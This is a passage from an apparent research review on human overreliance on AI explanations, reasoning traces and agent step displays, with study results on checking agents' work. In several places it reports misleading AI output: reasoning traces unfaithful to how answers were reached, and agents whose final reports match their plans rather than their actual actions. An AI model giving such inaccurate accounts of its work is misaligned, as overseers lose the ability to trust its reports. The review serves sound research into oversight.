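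With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from written replies. The outcome is also only loosely related to overreliance, because some suggestions were harmless. For example, a chatbot may be manipulative if it flatters a user before recommending the Louvre, but the user isn't making a mistake by going.

Other studies have also had disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions may make automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Participants in the meal experiment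 answered only 13 questions per design, including one for practice, too few to show whether people would eventually wait out the 30 seconds without thinking about the plate.

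## Experiments with language models: explanations, sources and quoted passages

In the apartment-price experiments, the formula on the screen was the model itself, so anyone who did the sums would get the same price. A chatbot's written reasons have no such fixed connection to its answer. A language model generates both as text, and it can write a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability to prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a usable paragraph each time.

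Such a paragraph may contain evidence for the answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. Users find faithfulness very hard to assess, and even developers struggle with it, but many users assume it anyway. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them took its responses as a more or less true account of how it had worked. Some believed this because of the step-by-step layout, others because the responses included sources.

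An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it contains facts that the reader can check. But those facts come from the same model as the answer, so confirming them usually means consulting another source. The explanation takes a few seconds to read, and the answer remains about as hard to verify as before.

### Explanations and links compared

Kim and colleagues preregistered their main experiment, which had 308 participants in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong on four of them.

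Theta's answers appeared alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. Every participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, which led to real and relevant web pages, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches. Participants did not find out during the task whether an answer was right.

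| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The overreliance figures are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one, so many participants would have picked it without any help. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

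Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = .002) and of wrong answers by about 5. The main text reports no separate test of the smaller rise, but its direction matches what Bansal and colleagues found with highlights and short arguments. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, and 28% of the time if it also gave an explanation.

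Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to almost 77%, which reversed most of that reduction.

Adding an explanation to the links can still help if the AI is right often enough. When Theta was wrong half of the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have answered 69.2% correctly with links alone and 74.2% with both. On that assumption, having both leads to more correct answers once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, although people also accept more of its errors.

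### Opening a link, noticing a contradiction

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they didn't.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them and 19.5% for people without links. People with links chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect who was already suspicious. More surprisingly, people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer the other 63% of the time, even with a relevant page open. Finding the right sentence on a web page takes time, and participants received the same payment however well they did.

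Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which put Brazil's share at roughly half rather than two thirds. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002).

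This resembles a maze route that runs through a wall, because the evidence against the answer is in plain view. Yet people accepted the answer about 70% of the time when the text underneath disproved it. Without any explanation, they accepted 73.2% of wrong answers (averaging the cases with and without links), so a contradictory explanation was only slightly better than none. The difference may not be due to the contradictions, which arose by accident in three questions whose answers people might have doubted anyway.

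### Passages from the source document

Readers who are given only a link have to find the relevant sentence themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the system finds it for them, using a tool that reads documents and fills in a table of facts about them. Researchers do this kind of work for literature reviews, and lawyers do it with evidence.

The 162 participants checked 15 table entries about three news articles on endangered animals. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One article described how conservationists in Scotland had protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by leaving food out for its predators. The correct entry for the main finding was that nest losses to predators had fallen from 53% to 22%. The wrong entry was that breeding success had risen by 35%, which sounds just as credible to someone who hasn't read the article.

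The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of support. One group saw the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the entry, according to a standard search method called BM25. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model, but not the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
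| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right entries rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. Overreliance was about 26% with the full article, 19% with the passages and 59% with the explanation. The explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. This difference is not visible in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .08). People with explanations missed more errors but rejected hardly any correct entries.

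The experiment comes close to directly comparing the effects of detail and ease of checking. The full article contained the most detail, but people with the passages caught at least as many errors in less time. This supports the idea that extra material helps only if it makes errors easier to find. People with the explanation took the least time, but their overreliance was more than twice as high as that of people with the article, so saving the reader time is not enough. For a table of 15 entries, people with passages would spend about two minutes longer than people with explanations and catch roughly two more of the four or five errors.

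In the inequality from the section on why people skip checking, c is the effort a check takes and d is the chance that it catches an error. The quoted passages lowered c while d stayed high. The explanations lowered c further but cut d by almost half. A person who reads a fluent explanation has made some effort and may feel that they have checked the answer, although they have only compared one piece of AI text with another.

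The explanation group had particular reason to be misled. Irons and colleagues told these participants that another AI would assess each entry and give reasons for its verdict, but they had instructed that AI to justify every entry, right or wrong. It sometimes pointed out that a wrong entry was wrong anyway. Participants could reasonably think they were getting a second opinion, and they had no article to compare it with. Explanations from a model told to look for mistakes might have done much better. Participants trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or passages, but they trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than the other groups did (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

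Passages have a weakness too, because they may leave out the decisive sentence. For simple entries, such as where a study took place, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .08). Missing sentences may also explain the higher rate of needless rejections with passages, since someone who can't find support for an entry in three paragraphs may assume it is wrong.

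Irons and colleagues also discarded data from articles where participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so their results come from people who looked at it. Kim and colleagues' participants mostly didn't look at theirs, so passages shown beside an answer may work better in practice than passages behind a button.

### Free access to the web

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each question with links to sources, and it was right on three and wrong on three. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot, as they could outside an experiment. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

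| Used at least once during the six questions | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Any outside page | 72% |
| An ordinary web page, including search results | 68% |
| Another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary | 41% |
| A further message to the same chatbot | 40% |
| Any of these | 87% |

Checking was common, but it depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for every question, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to send the same chatbot another message, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

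The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the visits to non-AI pages. Links are supposed to make checking easier, but these people preferred their own search, perhaps because the button was just as convenient or because they didn't want the chatbot to choose the evidence.

The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answer acted as an anchor, and that people stopped looking once they found a single page that supported it.

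Another reason is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answer to each question from the most common misleading search result. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. Someone who doubted the chatbot's answer and searched the web could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake. On another question, about the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right, the researchers admit that the chatbot's "wrong" date would be right under a slightly looser wording.

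People who used other AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend checking one AI against another. The evidence for this advice is thin, because a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who generally use such sources may just be better at finding information.

The chatbot's tone also had some effect. Half of the participants had a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but gave the same facts and links as the neutral version. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with this version (p = .030).

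Overreliance persisted, in that participants who trusted the chatbot did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. But all participants had access to the web, so the experiment can't show how much they would have overrelied on the chatbot without that access. They had also agreed to let an extension track their browsing, and people may check more than usual when they know researchers are watching.

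Yazan and colleagues had hoped to take all their questions from an existing set that chatbots had got wrong. By the time they ran the study, current models could answer most of that set, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. The questions that such models still get wrong may be ones on which web sources are also confusing, which would make a quick search less useful as a check.

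### Showing a model's intermediate reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show the trace, while others show a summary or hide it. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that a trace need not be a faithful record of how the model found its answer, although it looks like one, and that a model can reach a right answer after a trace that makes no sense.

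Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces with problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces are public, and judged whether they were right. Half were wrong, and every correct judgement earned 25 cents. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy rates.

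| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. These results are more favourable to the traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade people without informing them and that only the two-sided arguments improved their judgement.

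Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Yet false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same background.

Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so a five-point difference amounts to about five judgements. The two-sided arguments gave the lowest overreliance and may well be the best of these formats for catching errors, but the groups are too small to establish this, or to establish that showing a trace does harm.

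*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In one phase, participants also had relevant information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked.

| Agreement with the AI | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
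| Person and AI had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Person knew something the AI didn't | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports no difference between brief and extensive reasoning in either phase. When people had extra information, showing them reasoning increased their agreement with the AI (p < .001), but showing them more of it did not increase agreement further. This counts against the suspicion that longer text impresses people more because it looks like careful work. It doesn't support longer explanations either, since people who saw more of the reasoning were no more willing to use what they knew. The figures measure agreement rather than overreliance, and some of the additional agreement may have been sensible.

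Displayed reasoning can help people who are trying to find an error in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants examined reasoning in several formats, some of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. Plain step-by-step text helped them detect and locate the errors better than the formats they preferred. As in the maze experiments, the researchers put the errors in the visible text, whereas an unfaithful trace might not contain the real error.

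Readers also seem to check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer flaws in the reasoning behind it and reported more trust. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because someone who misses a flaw has no reason to disagree.

### Evidence from outside the model

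Text the model writes can raise or lower a reader's confidence in an answer, but it rarely gives the reader anything else to check the answer against. The table sorts the formats by whether they provide something to check against. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Format | Evidence independent of the model? | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
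| Explanation, Kim and colleagues | No | 83%, against 78% with the answer alone |
| Explanation, Irons and colleagues | No | 59%, against 26% with the full article |
| Reasoning trace, Palod and colleagues | No | 55%, against 53% with the answer alone |
| Arguments for and against, Palod and colleagues | No, but the reader sees an objection | 47%, against 53% with the answer alone |
| Explanation with a contradiction, Kim and colleagues | No, but the text disproves itself | 70%, against 83% for consistent explanations |
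| Links, Kim and colleagues | Yes, if the reader opens them | 68%, against 78% with the answer alone |
| Retrieved passages, Irons and colleagues | Yes | 19%, against 26% with the full article |

Formats that lead readers to outside evidence generally did better, but a contradiction or counterargument can help without such evidence because it gives the reader a specific point to examine. The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment were unusually independent of the model, since a search program chose them by matching words and they were quoted verbatim from the article. A model that picks its own quotations may leave out the sentence that shows its answer is wrong, and if it paraphrases them, the reader again has to trust the model's text.

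Links can also do harm when nobody follows them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Kim and colleagues used links to real and relevant pages, so their result is weak evidence about products that cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist.

People may not act on evidence even when it appears next to each claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) introduced an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with evidence for them. In an experiment, 26 participants each used both this interface and a simpler one. They trusted the AI less with *PaperTrail* (p = .015), but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly (p = .313). The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest change. An agent's step trace may provide source evidence or only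 an explanation, depending on whether it shows the pages the agent visited or only the agent's description of them.

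## User studies of agent step displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI's step trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They watched people work with the existing trace, tried three ways of summarising it, and then compared a new interface with the original.

### Working with the existing trace

Participants first ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while they are also doing something else. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults. These are the results for the rest:

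| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the aquarium task, a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, planned four visits in a year. The most common error was the agent's guess at the youth price, and the three participants who noticed it still didn't reach the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't supply them.

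The researchers scored the person and the agent as a team, and participants could change the plan or try again, so the ten wrong answers don't mean that people accepted ten wrong outputs after reading the trace. Participants also had only an hour with an unfamiliar program. Everyone used the same display, so the study can't show whether the trace helped or hindered them.

Several participants in the study looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the details of the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. Foldable steps suit this approach when errors look odd, but users may not check a guessed youth price, because it looks like any other price. Nine of the 12 participants also found the agent's text, screenshots or plans wordy or repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing the point the first time.

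### Three ways to summarise the steps

To reduce the reading, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order
- a short written justification with citations, where clicking on underlined words brought up the supporting screenshot
- a list of the requirements for a right answer, ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

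One requirement for a Friday train ticket might be that the agent had searched only for Friday trains, while one assumption for a museum membership might be that the family wouldn't bring guests.

Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the earlier study. The participants saw tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether each answer was right, or said they had too little information to tell. With each display, they judged two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which leave out one judgement per display.

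| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The large differences between displays may partly reflect the tasks, because each display had its own. The flowchart's 39% comes from only two wrong answers, and if those were unusually hard to spot, participants might have done badly with any display. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement, so the remaining 61% is not exactly an overreliance rate.

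The list of requirements took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer, including time spent thinking aloud and typing. People using it also turned to the agent's full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the list's advantage may come from that extra reading. If the advantage is real, the list made each check more likely to catch an error, but the check took longer.

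On average, participants liked the list best and the original trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the original trace came first because of its detail. The study had no condition with the trace alone, so it can't show whether they were right.

### When the process looks reasonable

Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have followed a similar one. Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical.

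A sensible method is a weak reason to accept an agent's answer, because the agent can carry it out badly. For example, an agent comparing aquarium day tickets with annual passes could sensibly look up the prices, multiply the cost of the day tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of that method could look the same whether the agent had read the youth price on the website or made it up.

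Some invented numbers show how little a reasonable process may prove. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that end with a right answer and 80% of those that end with a wrong one. Among the runs that look reasonable, the share with a wrong answer is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 17%

A user who goes through the whole process reduces the chance of an error only from 20% to 17%, but may well feel much surer than that reduction justifies.

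Looking at the process helps when the agent has left something out. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required. Participants also found the list of requirements confusing when they couldn't see how the agent had arrived at it. The researchers therefore wanted to keep the process in the display, although the display that emphasised it most had the worst results.

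Displayed evidence similarly gave people false assurance. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they saw support for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

An agent's report may make its process look tidier than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents planned, what they did and what they told the user at the end, using a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The final message referred to about one action in eleven. In the 2,327 sessions with records of all three, the more an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the actions.

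Part of this pattern may come from how it was measured. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its message cannot match the plan better than it matches the record of actions, so a better match to the plan is possible only when the agent departs from it. If the pattern is real, though, readers are most likely to get a neat account of the plan when the agent did something else.

### A new interface against the plain trace

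Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the more promising features in one interface. It kept the full trace and added the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to highlighted text and screenshots. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status remained unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

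Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks and their order across participants. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
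| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The paper's abstract reports that the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. The reduction may be real, but the interval for this difference includes zero. Only the interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers excludes zero, and it barely does.

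The paper doesn't count overreliance and underreliance separately, but readers can work out both counts from its averages. With the plain trace, people misjudged 13 answers. Their confidence when they rejected a right answer averaged 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is what two ratings of 1 and 2 produce. So people rejected two right answers and accepted 11 wrong ones. With the new interface, people misjudged 11 answers, and the paper lists no rejections of right answers, so all 11 errors were wrong answers accepted.

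| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All misjudged answers | 13 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

These counts also reproduce the published overall averages for time and confidence, so they are very probably right. Overreliance was 46% with both displays, so all of the improvement in accuracy came from two fewer needless rejections.

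The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the plain trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than about the right ones (5.05), so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have given them a fair chance of finding a mistake. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so confidence no longer helped to tell them apart. The figures for wrong answers come from only 11 judgements per display, and a larger study might well find a smaller change.

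Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand to match the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. One participant remarked that a tick looks 100% confident. Participants also often checked the parts of a task where it was easy to tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

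### Faster checks, same number of errors

People took about 15% less time to find errors with the new interface, but they accepted just as many errors. At first sight, this counts against the claim that easier checking reduces overreliance.

It is a weak test of that claim, however, because the theory mainly concerns whether people check at all, and here checking was everyone's task. Participants spent about four minutes even on the wrong answers they accepted (252 seconds with the plain trace and 234 with the new interface), so they missed those errors despite checking for that long. In terms of the earlier inequality, the problem was more a low d, the chance that a check catches the error, than a high c, the effort a check takes.

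Free use of the web may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Many participants did the task themselves, which would have helped them about equally in both conditions. The sample of 24 wrong answers per display is also too small to rule out a substantial effect. If we treat the judgements as independent, the results are compatible with a change in overreliance of almost 30 percentage points in either direction.

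A shorter check might matter more at work than in this experiment. Several participants said they wouldn't go to this much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it takes too much time or attention. Saving 40 seconds might persuade some of these people to check, an effect this experiment could not have detected.

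Still, the study shows why it matters which part of the check becomes easier. In the maze experiments, anyone who followed the line to the end would reach the wall. Links and highlights in an agent's trace take the reader more quickly to the evidence the agent used, but the error may depend on a page the agent never opened. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should. Making the trace easier to navigate doesn't make that kind of error easier to find.

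The new interface probably looks better with hand-made annotations than it would as a real product, because software would have to choose the requirements, assumptions and highlights, and would sometimes choose badly. But a program that tested each requirement independently of the agent's account might catch errors that these ticks concealed. The researchers didn't test such a program.

### A diagram of a coding agent's actions

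Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a much clearer benefit from a new display. Their program, VibeTrace, works with OpenCode, a coding agent that normally shows its work as a text log. VibeTrace turns the agent's recorded actions into a diagram, with an icon for each action and failed actions in red. Users can click an action to see the details.

Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different trace from a real coding session. They saw five of the traces in VibeTrace and five as OpenCode's log, and the researchers varied which traces appeared in which format.

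| | VibeTrace | Text log | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% | p < .01 |
| Average time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s | p < .001 |

A diagram of steps did very well in Yan and colleagues' study, although the flowchart had been the worst of the three summaries for Magentic-UI. The results probably differ because participants answered different kinds of questions. Yan and colleagues asked what an agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it, and a diagram of the process suits such questions. They didn't ask people whether to accept the agent's work, so the experiment measured how well people understood a trace, not whether they overrelied on an output. Participants who were asked what caused an error could also tell from the question that there was one.

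The red marks can only show failures that the software recognises, such as a command that returns an error message. An agent that guesses a ticket price may complete every action without an error message, so no red mark would appear. In a separate test with eight expert users, one person found three red marks in a long research task. One came from a search tool's usage limit and had done no harm, because the later searches worked. The other two showed why the agent had not produced the web page he wanted.

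*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and silent errors. Its 36 participants did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made a set of checks fail, or had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were highly confident in their judgement.

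Some of those who missed silent defects ran only general checks, some never produced any evidence that could have exposed the problem, and some saw such evidence but misread it. Similarly, the Magentic-UI participants spent four minutes on an answer and confirmed the arithmetic but overlooked the mistake.

The eight expert users also tried VibeTrace on two set tasks. Six spent most of their time in the diagram panel, and the other two spent over half their time in the conversation with the agent. Users typically began with the conversation and used the diagram to find a particular part of the work. However, the researchers had asked them to interpret what the agent was doing and look for errors, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often people would open such a diagram unprompted.

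### Reviewing the plan and approving each step

Users can also review an agent's plan before it starts or approve each action as it happens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people on Prolific. The agent carried out six simulated errands and ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than today's agents use.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group left both the plan and the actions to the agent, another could edit the plan, a third could supervise the actions, and the last could do both. People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite and split steps. People who supervised the actions saw each one before the agent carried it out and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action.

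The agent's original plans were flawed for three errands and correct for the other three. After seeing a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The figures below are for the 63 people who left everything to the agent. The trust rates are calculated from the paper's measure of "calibrated trust", which counts trust in a correct plan and distrust of a flawed one.

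| Errand | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

He et al. report that people trusted every plan at about the same rate, although the results ranged from almost always right to always wrong. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six plans would score exactly 50%, because three were flawed.

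Their measure somewhat overstates misplaced trust on the credit card errand. The agent paid the bill correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan, so people who expected a correct outcome were usually right. The currency errand is better evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants, yet almost nine in ten trusted the plan.

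The trip to Japan shows how a sound plan can mislead people. The agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could notice only by comparing the two. Among those who left everything to the agent, 63% misjudged the result after seeing it. Only 6% of this group had a correct result to wrongly distrust, so at least 57% trusted a wrong one.

Involving users in these two tasks helped, but not much. When users could edit the currency plan, the share of correct results rose from zero to 10–13%. When they approved each action of the Japan trip, it rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Most users could see the mistaken step and change it, but still ended up with a wrong result.

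Editing also damaged correct plans. In the alarm errand, the agent got the result right 89% to 95% of the time when people left its plan alone, and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Averaged over all six errands, correct results ranged from 47% to 56% across the four groups, with no significant difference. The meal experiment suggested that cognitive forcing functions may have a similar drawback.

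Most of the participants behind these results took an active part. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised actions tried to change the agent's choice at least once. People involved in both stages also reported a higher mental load. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the final results were right (a correlation of −0.20).

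The three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and the three correct plans were all for less risky tasks, so the study can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Participants couldn't lose money if a payment went wrong, and a correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence. Current agents also make fewer elementary planning mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so a larger share of their errors may be like the one in the Japan trip, where the agent carried out a sound plan badly.

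*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising agents that operate a computer for the user. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the choice of strategy had more effect on whether users encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them. Similarly, approving each action gave the people who planned the trip to Japan a chance to catch the wrong itinerary, but they still had to compare it with the request.

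## How people check agents in everyday work

The people in the Magentic-UI and VibeTrace studies were there to examine an agent's work. People who use agents at their jobs mostly want the work done, and they decide for themselves how much of it to check. Interviews, surveys and usage logs show what they do but can't isolate the effect of a display, because people choose their own tools, tasks and settings, and usually nobody knows which of the outputs they accepted were wrong. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are most common.

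### Shortcuts among experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. All 17 used agents at least weekly for their jobs, and 12 used them daily.

Developers put in most of their effort before the agent started and after it finished. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching was unnecessary because the agent finished small tasks quickly. If so, not watching may be riskier with agents that run for hours. Some developers also found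 it hard to correct an agent midway. One said redirecting it didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, reported reading and approving every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype made only for a demonstration. The cost-benefit account would predict this difference, because an error in such a prototype does little harm.

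To save time, the developers used four rules of thumb:

- The agent's plan is a fair account of what it did.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes will reveal any problem.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

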